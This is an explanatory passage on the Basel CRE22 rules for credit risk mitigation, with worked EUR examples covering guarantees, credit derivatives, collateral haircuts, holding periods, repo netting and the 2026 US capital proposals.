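Many swaps refer to a company's bonds, while the bank wants protection for a loan. Suppose a EUR 60 million swap refers to a bond that is worth 60% of its face value after a default, while the loan is worth only 40%. The seller pays 40% of EUR 60 million, or EUR 24 million, but the bank loses EUR 36 million on the same amount of lending. Lower-ranking debt normally loses at least as much as the loan, so CRE22 requires the reference debt to rank equally with the loan or below it. The same legal entity must owe both debts, and the debts must have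 enforceable cross-default or cross-acceleration clauses, which link a default or early repayment demand on one to the other.

### First-to-default contracts

A bank with five loans of EUR 20 million each might buy a single contract that pays out when the first borrower defaults and then ends. This is called a first-to-default swap, and other versions pay on the second or a later default. Under CRE22, banks get no capital relief for any of these contracts.

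The bank cannot know in advance which loan the contract will cover, so it cannot say which borrower's risk weight to replace. The protection also disappears after one default, possibly at the start of a recession that threatens the other four borrowers. Current American rules recognise such contracts, but the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2026), a draft published in March, would end that recognition. According to Cadwalader's *The U.S. Basel III Endgame Reproposal* (2026), the agencies' reason is that such contracts cover a specified number of defaults and do not provide continuous or comprehensive protection for the whole pool.

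Counting the protection as zero still understates what the bank has bought, because the contract covers the bank in full if only one of the five borrowers defaults. The treatment is also uneven, since a bank that sells this protection must hold capital against it, while the buyer gets no reduction in its capital requirement.

### Who may provide protection

Governments, public bodies, multilateral development banks, banks, securities firms and other regulated financial institutions, including insurers, qualify as protection providers if their risk weight is lower than the debtor's. Under CRE22, governments include the International Monetary Fund, the European Central Bank and the European Union.

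The rules for other companies depend on whether national law allows the use of external credit ratings. Where it does, any company with a rating can provide protection for an ordinary loan. Protection for a securitisation needs a provider rated at least BBB– now and at least A– when it gave the protection. Where the law does not allow ratings, the provider must be "investment grade", meaning here that it can meet its commitments whatever the economic conditions. It or its parent must also have securities outstanding on a recognised exchange, and the provider's creditworthiness must not be positively correlated with the exposure it guarantees.

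A parent company may guarantee its subsidiary's debt, although trouble in the group can easily affect both companies. In countries that do not allow ratings, the bank must consider the credit risk of the whole group and find no positive correlation between the parent's credit risk and the subsidiary's. This is stricter than the general rule, which bans only "material" positive correlation. Where ratings are allowed, only the general rule applies.

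American rules require a guarantor to have issued unsecured debt that is investment grade without outside support. A sound company that has never issued such debt therefore does not qualify. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC propose to keep this condition and to widen its use in a framework for the largest banks, where it now applies only to guarantees of securitisations. They also asked for alternatives that would still give confidence that a guarantor will perform.

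### Calculating the effect

Once the contract and the provider qualify, the calculation is short. For an exposure *E* with protected amount *P*, a debtor's risk weight *r* and a provider's risk weight *g*:

Risk-weighted assets = *P* × *g* + (*E* − *P*) × *r*

Suppose a bank with a 20% risk weight guarantees EUR 60 million of the loan:

- Protected part: EUR 60 million × 20% = EUR 12 million
- Unprotected part: EUR 40 million × 100% = EUR 40 million
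- Risk-weighted assets: EUR 52 million
- Minimum capital: EUR 52 million × 8% = EUR 4.16 million

The guarantee saves EUR 3.84 million of capital. If the guarantor's risk weight were 50%, risk-weighted assets would be EUR 70 million and the saving would be EUR 2.4 million.

This assumes that the lender bears 40% of every loss and the guarantor 60%. If the lender lost EUR 50 million, the guarantor would pay 30 million. A contract could instead make the guarantor pay the first EUR 60 million of losses, and it would then bear all 50 million. If it covered only losses above EUR 40 million, it would pay 10 million. Where the risk is split by seniority in this way, the bank has to use the securitisation rules instead.

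Substitution is cautious in one respect, because it treats the protected part of the loan as a direct loan to the guarantor, even though the bank loses money on that part only if both the company and the guarantor fail. Suppose the company has a 2% chance of defaulting in a given year, the guarantor has a 0.1% chance, and the two are unrelated. The chance that both default is 0.002%, a fiftieth of the guarantor's own risk. The rules for banks that use internal ratings, reproduced in the Basel Committee's *Hedging of counterparty credit risk exposures* (2025), explicitly forbid banks from taking this "double default" effect into account.

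The caution is easy to defend because the failures may well be related. In 2008 the insurer AIG and several bond insurers got into trouble at the same time as the mortgage debt they had protected.

### When a derivative omits restructuring

Some credit derivatives do not cover restructuring. If the company persuades its lenders to accept lower interest or later repayment, the bank takes a loss and the seller owes nothing. CRE22 partly recognises such a contract if it meets the other requirements. If the derivative is no larger than the loan, 60% of its amount counts.

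For a EUR 60 million derivative from a seller with a 20% risk weight, the bank treats EUR 36 million of the loan as protected:

- Protected part: EUR 36 million × 20% = EUR 7.2 million
- Unprotected part: EUR 64 million × 100% = EUR 64 million
- Risk-weighted assets: EUR 71.2 million
- Minimum capital: EUR 5.70 million

The saving falls from EUR 3.84 million to EUR 2.30 million. A derivative for the full EUR 100 million would count as EUR 60 million and give the same result as the guarantee. Buying more than that would not help, because the recognised amount cannot exceed 60% of the loan.

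CRE22 does not explain why the figure is 60%. The reduction is the same however likely a debtor's lenders are to agree to a restructuring. But loans to companies can get full credit on two conditions. Any change to the loan's maturity, principal, interest, currency or ranking must require every lender's consent, and the country whose law governs the loan must have a well-established bankruptcy code that allows an orderly reorganisation.

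Current American rules make the same 40% cut, but the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC have proposed a similar exception. If the derivative refers to a different debt, that debt would also need a unanimous-consent clause or an equivalent rule of law. The bank would have to document a legal review showing that the US Bankruptcy Code, or a similar regime, applies to its loan. If the bank met these conditions, risk-weighted assets in the example would fall from EUR 71.2 million to EUR 52 million.

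The agencies reason that a bank with a veto will accept a restructuring only if it expects to do better than in bankruptcy, where the derivative would pay. If the bank refuses and the company cannot cure its default, bankruptcy triggers the payment. The veto therefore closes most of the gap in protection, but it also gives a protected bank a reason to reject a restructuring that might have saved the company.

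The agencies asked whether a looser condition, such as consent from every party directly harmed by a restructuring, would be enough. They also asked about relaxing the rule that one legal entity must owe both the loan and the reference debt. A derivative that referred to the debt of another company in the borrower's group might then qualify if their shared parent guaranteed that debt and a binding cross-default clause linked the parent to the loan.

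### Losses below a payment threshold

A provider may agree to pay only when a loss exceeds a set threshold. The bank then bears the first part of any loss, and CRE22 gives that part a risk weight of 1250%. Since 1250% × 8% = 100%, the bank must hold one euro of capital for every euro below the threshold.

Suppose the EUR 60 million guarantee excludes the first EUR 1 million of loss, so that only EUR 59 million of the loan is protected:

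- Below the threshold: EUR 1 million × 1250% = EUR 12.5 million
- Protected part: EUR 59 million × 20% = EUR 11.8 million
- Unprotected part: EUR 40 million × 100% = EUR 40 million
- Risk-weighted assets: EUR 64.3 million

An exclusion worth less than 2% of the guarantee raises minimum capital from EUR 4.16 million to EUR 5.14 million. If the threshold were about EUR 3.9 million, the guarantee would save no capital. The high weight makes sense because almost any default would use up the first million, whereas losing the whole loan is much rarer.

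Derivatives often have another kind of threshold, which sets how large a missed payment must be to count as a credit event. Cadwalader notes that it is usually $1 million in contracts on the industry's standard terms. For derivatives on securitised pools of loans, the American proposal would require the threshold to match standard market practice, so that a bank could not set it so high that material losses could build up without a payout.

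### Protection paid for in advance

A guarantee exposes the bank to the guarantor's failure. The bank can avoid this risk by taking the money upfront, as it does with credit-linked notes. The Basel rules and European law both treat these notes as cash collateral when the bank itself issues them. CRE22 does not restrict who may buy them in the way it restricts other protection providers.

American rules have no category that fits these notes. According to Cadwalader, banks have had to ask the Federal Reserve for permission case by case, without knowing when or how it would decide, and subject to a $20 billion limit on issuance. The March 2026 proposals would replace this process with a new type of mitigant, "eligible prepaid credit protection". Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) confirms that the drafts for the largest banks and for other banks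 both include it.

The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC set eight conditions for the arrangement:

1. It is in writing.
2. It is unconditional.
3. It covers all the payments due on the protected loan, or a fixed proportion of them.
4. It fixes the amount and timing of what the bank owes the investors, and these terms can change only if the bank breaks the agreement.
5. An investor's insolvency does not change those payments.
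6. It is legally valid and enforceable in the relevant jurisdictions.
7. After a missed payment or another agreed credit event, the bank can promptly deduct its loss from what it owes, without the investors' involvement.
8. Its cost does not rise if the borrower's credit quality falls.

Several of these repeat the tests for guarantees, but the insolvency condition and the right to deduct losses are specific to prepaid protection. Because the bank can help itself to the money, the protected part of the loan gets a 0% risk weight. If the bank sold EUR 60 million of notes against the running loan, only the remaining EUR 40 million would count, and minimum capital would be EUR 3.2 million, compared with 4.16 million under the guarantee. (The draft for smaller banks would also lower the usual risk weight for companies from 100% to 95%.)

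The agencies were less sure that the accounts would always show the full protection. Some banks record their notes at fair value, which moves with interest rates as well as with losses on the loan. If EUR 60 million of notes were recorded at EUR 55 million when the loan failed, cancelling them would offset only EUR 55 million of the loss. The agencies asked whether to measure protection by this carrying value instead of the notes' face value. They also asked whether a bank might suffer a loss before the contract allowed it to reduce what it owes, so that its capital would fall in the meantime.

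### Hedging an exposure that changes in size

So far the amount at risk has been fixed at the EUR 100 million the company owes. The exposure on a derivative, however, changes with the market. A bank may be owed nothing today but a large sum by the time its counterparty defaults, so protection with a fixed limit can prove too small.

Under the earlier rules, a bank could match the protection to the exposure calculated today and treat that whole exposure as covered. The Basel Committee's October 2025 amendment changes this for guarantees and credit derivatives with a fixed or maximum payout. The bank now has to calculate the exposure as if the protection were the same amount of cash collateral. The remaining exposure is treated as unprotected and keeps the counterparty's risk weight.

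The standard formula for derivatives without margin calls is:

Exposure = 1.4 × (replacement cost + multiplier × add-on)

Replacement cost is the derivatives' current value minus any collateral, with a minimum of zero. The add-on allows for how much their value may change before a default. The multiplier reduces the add-on when collateral exceeds the current value:

Multiplier = the lower of 1 and 0.05 + 0.95 × exp[(*V* − *C*) / (1.9 × add-on)]

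Here *V* is the derivatives' value and *C* is the collateral. In the Committee's example, the derivatives are worth $0 and the add-on is $10. With no collateral the multiplier is 1, so the exposure is $14. The bank then buys a $14 credit default swap. If the swap is treated as cash, the multiplier falls to 50.47% and the exposure to $7.07, so only $6.93 counts as protected.

If the counterparty's risk weight is 100% and the swap seller's is 20%, risk-weighted assets would be $2.80 under the earlier rule and $8.46 under the new one. More protection would reduce the remaining exposure, but never to zero, because the multiplier cannot fall below 5%. If a contract paid only half of any loss, up to $14, the Committee's suggested formula would leave $8.87 unprotected.

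The Committee's stricter draft of November 2024 also set a minimum for the unprotected part, equal to the original exposure minus the most the protection could pay. As iason's *Hedging of Counterparty Credit Risk Exposures* (2025) reports, ISDA and the Institute of International Finance, a trade body for financial firms, argued that the draft overstated the remaining risk. The final version drops the minimum.

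This concession makes no difference in the example above, but it matters when the derivatives already have a positive value. If they are worth $20 and the add-on is still $10, the exposure is $42. Protection of $10 reduces the exposure by $14, to $28, because the formula multiplies each dollar of collateral by 1.4. The draft would have kept the unprotected part at $32 or more. A bank's exposure can therefore fall by more than the protection could ever pay, although cash collateral already receives the same treatment.

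The amendment does not apply to securitisations, or to securities financing that a bank measures with its own models. The Basel Committee's members have agreed to adopt it as soon as practical and within three years. Supervisors will watch for banks that restructure derivatives to avoid the new calculation, and for sellers that offer unlimited protection for the same reason.

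## Calculating the credit for collateral: the simple and comprehensive approaches

In CRE22, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision gives banks two methods for calculating how much capital qualifying collateral saves. The simple approach replaces the borrower's risk weight, while the comprehensive approach reduces the exposure. A bank must use the same method throughout its banking book, so it cannot choose whichever gives the lower capital requirement for each loan.

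Suppose the company in the running example pledges EUR 80 million of bonds issued by an unrelated company. The bonds are rated AA, mature in four years and are in the same currency as the loan. The pledge lasts for the loan's whole term.

### The simple approach

The part of the loan that the collateral's market value covers takes the collateral's risk weight, and the rest keeps the borrower's. A company with an AA rating has a risk weight of 20%:

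- Covered part: EUR 80 million × 20% = EUR 16 million
- Uncovered part: EUR 20 million × 100% = EUR 20 million
- Risk-weighted assets: EUR 36 million
- Minimum capital: EUR 36 million × 8% = EUR 2.88 million

The bank applies no haircut, although it needs to revalue the bonds only every six months and their price could fall a long way in that time. Two other conditions make up for this. The pledge must last at least as long as the loan, so a pledge that ended a month early would earn no credit. The risk weight on the covered part also generally cannot go below 20%, even if the collateral's weight is 0%.

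The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC have the same floor in their rules, and say it helps to address the risk that the collateral will fall in value. The Basel Committee also relies on the floor to address currency risk, so it makes no separate deduction under the simple approach when the collateral is in a foreign currency.

For a borrower with a 100% risk weight, the 20% floor has the same effect as a 20% haircut, because each euro of collateral reduces risk-weighted assets by 80 cents. The reduction is smaller for safer borrowers. If the borrower were a bank with a 20% risk weight, the collateral would make no difference, because the covered and uncovered parts would have the same weight. Once the bonds cover the whole EUR 100 million, pledging more doesn't reduce the risk-weighted assets below EUR 20 million.

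The result also depends heavily on who issued the collateral. Bonds from an A-rated company have a 50% risk weight, which would raise risk-weighted assets from EUR 36 million to EUR 60 million. Main-index shares are eligible collateral, but CRE20, the chapter on individual exposures, gives most shares a risk weight of 250%. Substituting that for the borrower's 100% would increase the capital requirement, which the rules forbid. The bank would therefore hold the full EUR 8 million.

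### Exceptions to the 20% floor

The part of a loan covered by cash on deposit with the lender, in the same currency as the loan, gets a 0% risk weight. If the company had pledged EUR 80 million in cash, only the other EUR 20 million of the loan would add to risk-weighted assets. If the cash is held at another bank in a non-custodial arrangement, and is pledged unconditionally and irrevocably to the lender, the covered part takes that bank's risk weight.

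Government securities with a 0% risk weight can also be exempt from the floor if they are in the loan's currency and the lender first takes 20% off their market value. (The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision had proposed 30% in 2001.) In the running example, EUR 80 million of such bonds would count as EUR 64 million at 0%, leaving EUR 36 million at 100%, so risk-weighted assets would be the same as under the floor. The exemption lowers risk-weighted assets when there is more collateral than debt. With EUR 125 million of government bonds, the discounted value covers the whole loan and risk-weighted assets are zero, compared with EUR 20 million under the floor. The exemption also helps with safer borrowers. If the company's risk weight were 50%, risk-weighted assets would be EUR 18 million with the exemption and EUR 26 million under the floor.

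The last exemption is for some repo-style transactions, in which one party sells securities and agrees to buy them back, or lends them against collateral. The covered part gets a 10% risk weight if the transaction meets eight conditions:

1. Both sides consist of cash or of government or public-sector securities with a 0% risk weight.
2. Both sides are in the same currency.
3. The transaction is overnight, or the parties revalue both sides and adjust the margin every day.
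4. If the counterparty misses a margin call, no more than four business days should pass between the last valuation before the failure and the sale of the collateral.
5. Settlement takes place through a system proven for that type of transaction.
6. The parties use standard market documents for repos in those securities.
7. The contract allows immediate termination if the counterparty fails to deliver cash, securities or margin, or otherwise defaults.
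8. After any default, the bank has an unfettered and enforceable right to seize and sell the collateral at once, even if the counterparty is insolvent.

The risk weight falls to 0% if the counterparty is a "core market participant". National supervisors decide who belongs to this group, which may include governments, central banks, banks, securities firms, regulated pension funds, qualifying central counterparties and certain insurers and mutual funds.

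### The American proposal

The American version of the simple approach currently excludes collateral that is in a different currency from the loan or whose pledge ends before the loan does. In March 2026 the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC proposed to recognise both kinds at a reduced value. Cadwalader (2026) lists this among the main changes to the rules on credit risk mitigation.

The draft's treatment of bankruptcy stays may matter more for ordinary loans. When an American borrower goes bankrupt, the law usually imposes a stay, which temporarily stops creditors from seizing collateral. The agencies acknowledge that banks have therefore generally been unable to use the simple approach for secured loans. Under the draft, a possible stay would no longer rule out the collateral, as long as the bank had a well-founded basis for concluding that it could exercise its rights in a timely manner.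 Ordinary loans depend on this change because they fall outside the American equivalent of the comprehensive approach, which covers only margin loans, repo-style transactions and derivatives.

The agencies would add two protections. If a third party pledged the collateral, that party's bankruptcy must not end or impair the bank's rights. The bank must also be able to show that it can protect those rights in practice. In the agencies' example, a borrower has promised to keep money on deposit, but the bank's deposit system doesn't record the promise and would allow a withdrawal. The agencies also asked whether banks should revalue collateral quarterly instead of every six months.

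Even so, the bonds in the running example would save no capital under the change. The draft for smaller banks gives companies a 95% risk weight whatever their rating, so the bond issuer's weight would be the same as the borrower's. Cash or government bonds as collateral would save some capital.

### The formula for the comprehensive approach

Under the comprehensive approach, the borrower's risk weight applies to the whole of a smaller exposure:

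*E*\* = max{0, *E* × (1 + *H*e) − *C* × (1 − *H*c − *H*fx)}

The symbols have these meanings:

- *E*\* is the exposure after the bank has taken account of the collateral.
- *E* is the current value of the exposure.
- *H*e is the haircut for the exposure.
- *C* is the current value of the collateral.
- *H*c is the haircut for the collateral.
- *H*fx is a further haircut for a currency mismatch, which is zero in this example.

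The bank multiplies *E*\* by the borrower's risk weight to get risk-weighted assets. The calculation does not use the collateral's risk weight, and the credit quality of the collateral's issuer affects the result only through the size of the haircut.

The exposure has its own haircut because a bank may lend securities instead of cash. If it lends bonds worth EUR 100 million and their price rises before the borrower defaults, replacing them will cost more than EUR 100 million. For a cash loan, *H*e is zero, so the formula for the loan in our example is EUR 100 million − EUR 80 million × (1 − *H*c).

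### The standard haircuts

The Basel Committee sets the haircuts. This table gives them, as percentages, for countries that allow external ratings:

| Type and rating of bond | Up to 1 year left | 1–3 years | 3–5 years | 5–10 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, AAA to AA– | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Government, A+ to BBB– | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Government, BB+ to BB– | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
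| Company or bank, AAA to AA– | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Company or bank, A+ to BBB– | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Securitisation, AAA to AA– | 2 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Securitisation, A+ to BBB– | 4 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 24 |

Cash in the same currency as the exposure has no haircut. Gold and shares or convertible bonds in a main index take a 20% haircut, and other shares and convertible bonds on a recognised exchange take 30%. Unrated bank bonds that qualify take the same haircuts as bonds rated A+ to BBB–. If a bank lends out securities that would not be eligible as collateral, it adds 30% to the exposure.

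The haircuts rise with maturity because the prices of longer bonds are more sensitive to interest rates. A one-percentage-point rise in rates lowers the price of a typical four-year bond by a little under 4% and that of a ten-year bond by about 8%.

Countries that do not allow external ratings have a second table that uses a government's risk weight instead of its rating. All other investment-grade bonds, apart from securitisations, get the haircuts in the A+ to BBB– row. A bank in such a country would take 6% off the AA bonds in the example instead of 4%, because it has no approved way of showing that they are better than BBB–.

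### Where the numbers come from

CRE22 lists the haircuts but not the data or confidence level behind them. In 2001 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision said it had calibrated its draft haircuts to approximately a 99% confidence interval over ten business days. On this basis, a bond with a 4% haircut should lose less than 4% of its value in about 99 out of 100 ten-day periods.

The Committee then adjusted the figures for illiquidity and survivorship bias. Recorded prices come from actual trades, and a bank that has to sell a large holding of a thinly traded bond may get much less. Survivorship bias arises if the data cover only bonds whose issuers did not default, because the data then leave out the worst price falls. The Committee did not say how large either adjustment was. It called the numbers provisional and asked for suggestions on data sources and on how to account for both problems.

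The haircut for company and bank bonds with more than ten years to maturity has since risen from 8% to 12% in the top rating group and from 12% to 20% in the next. The haircut for gold has risen from 15% to 20%, while the haircut for BB-rated government bonds has fallen from 20% to 15%.

The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC used a more specific benchmark for their own 2026 draft, deriving the haircuts for investment-grade non-government bonds from ten-day price swings during the 2008 financial crisis. Although this benchmark depends on one crisis, it is easier to defend than an average over calm and bad years, because a bank is more likely to be selling collateral in a bad year.

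A fixed table can also go out of date. The Committee acknowledged in 2001 that the haircuts stay the same between reviews while volatility and liquidity change unpredictably. It asked supervisors to watch for banks that exploit this, for example by taking bonds as collateral that have become riskier than their haircuts imply. Banks' own estimates would have kept the haircuts current, but CRE22 no longer provides for them.

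### Holding periods

The table assumes that ten business days pass before the bank can close out the transaction. The real period depends on how old the last valuation is, how soon the bank notices a default and how long it needs to seize and sell the collateral. CRE22 sets a minimum for each type of transaction:

- five business days for repo-style transactions with daily remargining
- ten for derivatives and margin lending with daily remargining
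- 20 for secured loans with daily revaluation

Secured loans have the longest period because their contracts generally don't let the bank call for more collateral when prices fall. Even if the bonds lose value every day, the bank may be unable to act until the borrower defaults.

Some groups of netted transactions need longer periods than these. If the number of trades exceeds 5,000 at any point in a quarter, the minimum for the next quarter is 20 days. It is also 20 days if any trade involves illiquid collateral, which broadly means collateral for which a firm in a stressed market could not get several price quotations within two days without moving the price or accepting a discount. Repeated disputes over margin calls double the period.

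The bank converts the ten-day haircut from the table, *H*10, with this formula:

*H* = *H*10 × √[(*N*R + *T*M − 1) / 10]

*T*M is the minimum holding period. *N*R is the number of business days between revaluations for a secured loan, or between margin adjustments for other transactions. The formula adds the two because the last valuation may already be out of date when the borrower defaults. With weekly revaluation, that valuation can be four days older than with daily revaluation, so the bank allows for 24 days of price changes instead of 20.

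For the running loan, *T*M is 20 and the haircut in the table is 4%. With daily revaluation, *N*R is 1:

- Haircut: 4% × √(20 / 10) = 5.66%
- Value of the bonds after the haircut: EUR 80 million × (1 − 0.0566) = EUR 75.5 million
- Exposure after collateral: EUR 100 million − EUR 75.5 million = EUR 24.5 million
- Risk-weighted assets: EUR 24.5 million × 100% = EUR 24.5 million
- Minimum capital: EUR 1.96 million

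Less frequent revaluation increases the haircut:

| Revaluation | Business days between valuations | Haircut | Risk-weighted assets (EUR million) | Minimum capital (EUR million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 1 | 5.66% | 24.5 | 1.96 |
| Weekly | 5 | 6.20% | 25.0 | 2.00 |
| Monthly | 21 | 8.00% | 26.4 | 2.11 |
| Every six months | 125 | 15.18% | 32.1 | 2.57 |

Revaluing the collateral daily instead of weekly saves only about EUR 35,000 of capital on a EUR 100 million loan. If capital costs the bank 10% a year, that is worth EUR 3,500 a year, which would hardly cover the cost of the extra work unless the same system served many loans.

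The frequency of revaluation matters much more for volatile collateral. The haircut on main-index shares is 28.3% if the bank revalues them daily and 66.0% if it revalues them every 90 business days, which leaves only 34% of their value as credit. The Committee's 2001 formula divided the collateral by one plus the haircut instead of subtracting the haircut, so the same shares would have counted for 60% of their value, before any deduction for the w factor. The two methods give nearly the same result when haircuts are small, but subtraction gives much less credit when they are large. For shares outside the main indices, the haircut reaches 100% when the bank revalues them about every 92 business days, and the collateral then gets no credit.

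### What the square-root rule assumes

The formula contains a square root because it assumes that a bond's daily price changes have the same variance every day and that each change is unrelated to earlier ones. The variances then add up, so the variance over 20 days is twice the variance over ten. Standard deviation is the square root of variance, so the typical price move grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. It less than doubles because rises on some days offset falls on others.

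Scaling a 99% haircut in the same way also requires that the average daily change be close to zero and that the distribution of price changes keep the same shape over longer periods, as a normal distribution does.

In practice, however, volatile days tend to cluster, and if many lenders have to sell the same bond, one day's fall can cause the next. In the extreme case, where every day's fall repeats the last, the price move grows in proportion to time, and a 4% haircut over ten days becomes 8% over 20. Risk-weighted assets for the loan backed by AA bonds would then be only modestly higher, at EUR 26.4 million instead of 24.5 million. With EUR 80 million of main-index shares as collateral, they would be EUR 52 million instead of 42.6 million.

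In a sudden collapse like Steinhoff's, almost the whole loss can happen on one day, so a longer holding period is little help in estimating its size. For this type of risk, the bank has to rely on the eligibility checks and the starting haircut.

### Mixed collateral

Borrowers often pledge several kinds of asset. The bank then uses an average haircut, weighted by the value of each asset:

*H* = Σ *a*i × *H*i

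Here *a*i is an asset's share of the total value and *H*i is its haircut. Suppose the EUR 80 million consisted of EUR 50 million of the AA bonds and EUR 30 million of main-index shares:

- Ten-day haircut: 62.5% × 4% + 37.5% × 20% = 10%
- Haircut for a secured loan with daily revaluation: 10% × √2 = 14.1%
- Exposure after collateral: EUR 100 million − EUR 80 million × 0.859 = EUR 31.3 million

The average gives no credit for diversification, so a borrower gains nothing by spreading its collateral across many issuers. This makes the formula somewhat cautious, because bonds and shares rarely have their worst fortnight together, and a mixture should be steadier than the average implies. The formula is also simple. As the Committee pointed out in 2001, it gives the same result as splitting the loan and matching a piece of it to each asset.

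The rule for investment funds is harsher. The bank must use the highest haircut that applies to any security the fund is allowed to hold. A bond fund whose terms allow it to buy a few shares outside the main indices would therefore get a 30% haircut, even if it had never bought any. The bank can use the weighted average only if it can apply the "look-through approach" to the fund, which means calculating from the fund's own investments.

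### Government repos with no haircut

Suppose a bank lends EUR 100 million of seven-year AAA government bonds and receives EUR 100 million in cash. The ten-day haircut of 4% becomes 2.83% over the five-day holding period for repos, so the bank's exposure is EUR 102.83 million − EUR 100 million, or EUR 2.83 million. The other party has the same exposure, because it has lent EUR 100 million in cash and holds bonds that count for only EUR 97.17 million. Both need capital, because the bank loses if the bonds rise in value before the other party defaults, and the other party loses if they fall before the bank defaults.

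A supervisor may set the haircut at zero if the transaction meets the eight conditions for repos listed earlier and the counterparty is a core market participant. The exposure in the example would then fall to zero. If one country's supervisor does this for repos in its own government's securities, supervisors elsewhere may let their banks apply a zero haircut to the same transactions.

In 2001 the Basel Committee justified the exemption by saying that the credit risk may be very small when the documents are sound, the securities are liquid, the counterparty is experienced and settlement is quick. However, most of these conditions reduce the chance of a delay, and none stops a government bond from falling in price within the four days allowed. Zero is therefore best understood as a decision that the remaining risk is too small to justify a charge, rather than as an estimate of that risk.

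### Netting many securities at once

Repos under a master netting agreement need a different calculation. Adding up a haircut for every security would assume that everything the bank has lent rises in price while everything it has borrowed falls. CRE22 has a separate formula for these portfolios, and the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC propose to adopt it:

*E*\* = max{0, Σ*E*i − Σ*C*j + 0.4 × net exposure + 0.6 × gross exposure / √*N* + Σ(*E*fx × *H*fx)}

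The first two terms are the value of everything the bank has lent or posted, minus the value of everything it has received. The next two allow for future price changes, and the last deals with foreign currencies.

To calculate the net exposure, the bank multiplies its position in each security by the haircut, counting securities it has lent as positive and those it has borrowed as negative. It then adds up the results and ignores the sign of the total. This term represents movements of the whole market. If all bonds rise together, a bank loses on those it has lent and gains on those it has borrowed, so the losses and gains largely cancel out.

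The gross exposure is the same sum without the minus signs. It represents price changes peculiar to one security, which don't cancel out in this way. They do partly average out across many securities, so the bank divides the gross exposure by the square root of *N*, the number of different securities. The reasoning is the same as for holding periods, but applies to unrelated securities instead of unrelated days. A security doesn't count towards *N* if its net position is less than a tenth of the largest, so a bank can't reduce its requirement by adding dozens of tiny positions.

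The next table applies the formula to EUR 100 million of positions in AAA government bonds, each with a 2.83% haircut. The positions are of equal size, and what the bank has lent equals in value what it has received:

| Portfolio | Net term (EUR million) | Gross term (EUR million) | Exposure (EUR million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bond lent against cash | 1.13 | 1.70 | 2.83 |
| 20 bonds lent against cash | 1.13 | 0.38 | 1.51 |
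| One bond lent, another borrowed | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Ten bonds lent, ten others borrowed | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

With a single bond, the formula gives the same result as the ordinary one because the weights, 0.4 and 0.6, add to 1. The exposure falls as the portfolio becomes more varied or better balanced.

The formula can be too generous in both respects. *N* counts securities, not issuers, so ten bonds from one government count as ten even though their prices move almost in step. The American agencies have asked for alternatives to this count. The net term also assumes that all securities move in the same direction. In a crisis, investors often sell shares and buy government bonds. A bank that has lent government bonds and borrowed shares would then lose on both, but the formula offsets one haircut against the other.

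### Choosing between the approaches

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision designed the simple approach for banks that take little collateral and would find it too costly to calculate haircuts for every transaction. In return for less work, it expected them to hold more capital overall. For the running loan the difference depends on what the company pledges. These figures assume EUR 80 million of collateral and daily revaluation:

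| Collateral | Simple approach: risk-weighted assets (EUR million) | Comprehensive approach: risk-weighted assets (EUR million) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash on deposit with the lender | 20 | 20 |
| Four-year government bonds, AA | 36 | 22.3 |
| Four-year company bonds, AA | 36 | 24.5 |
| Four-year company bonds, A | 60 | 26.8 |
| Main-index shares | 100 | 42.6 |

The gap between the AA and A bonds is EUR 24 million under the simple approach and EUR 2.3 million under the comprehensive one. The second figure seems closer to the real difference in risk, because a bank that can sell the bonds within a month of a default has little reason to care whether their issuer will still be solvent in four years.

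The simple approach can give lower risk-weighted assets than the comprehensive approach. If the AA bonds had more than ten years left to maturity and the bank revalued them monthly, the haircut would be 24% and risk-weighted assets would be EUR 39.2 million under the comprehensive approach, compared with EUR 36 million under the simple approach. The simple approach does not account for the extra price risk in long bonds.

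The simple approach also has the advantage that its floor leaves some capital in place. Under the comprehensive approach, EUR 106 million of the AA bonds would reduce the requirement on the loan to zero, while under the simple approach the bank would still hold EUR 1.6 million of capital. A haircut set at 99% confidence should prove too small in about one in 100 defaults even if the calibration is right, and it makes no allowance for a pledge that fails in court. The w factor would have kept a minimum charge for such cases. Without it, the comprehensive approach depends entirely on the eligibility checks and the supervisor to deal with them.

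For a bank with a few secured loans to companies, the simple approach may well be worth the extra capital it requires. A bank that trades heavily with other banks has much less choice. Many of its counterparties already have a 20% risk weight, so under the simple approach their collateral would not reduce its capital requirement, except under the exemptions for cash, government securities and certain repos.

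## Adjusting for currency and maturity mismatches

The calculations for the running loan have so far assumed that the collateral is in euros and that the pledge lasts for all four years. If either assumption is wrong, the collateral protects the bank less than its value after the price haircut suggests. Under CRE22, a bank using the comprehensive approach makes one deduction for a currency mismatch and another for a maturity mismatch. It does the same for guarantees, credit derivatives and netting. (The simple approach ignores currency and gives no credit for a pledge that ends early.)

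### Why currency risk is contingent

Suppose the company's EUR 80 million of AA bonds are denominated in dollars. If the dollar falls by 10% and the company keeps paying, the bank loses nothing, because the company still owes it EUR 100 million. The bank loses only if the company also defaults and the bonds then fetch too few euros to repay the loan. In its 2001 draft, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision called this a "contingent risk". It differs from outright foreign-exchange risk, which a bank takes when it owns dollar assets itself and loses whenever the dollar falls.

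The capital calculation treats default and exchange-rate changes separately. The company's risk weight reflects the chance of default, and the currency haircut covers possible exchange-rate changes before the bank sells the bonds. This is reasonable if these risks are unrelated. But if the company earns most of its income from exports to the United States, a weak dollar reduces both its profits and the value of its collateral. The haircut is no higher for such a company, so only the independence test could detect the link.

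### The currency haircut

The haircut for a currency mismatch, *H*fx, is 8% for a ten-day holding period with daily revaluation. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision uses this figure for every pair of currencies, and it has not changed since the 2001 draft. Banks scale it by the same square-root rule as the price haircut. For the running loan, with its 20-day holding period and daily revaluation:

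- Price haircut, as before: 5.66%
- Currency haircut: 8% × √2 = 11.31%
- Value of the bonds after both haircuts: EUR 80 million × (1 − 0.0566 − 0.1131) = EUR 66.4 million
- Exposure after collateral: EUR 100 million − EUR 66.4 million = EUR 33.6 million
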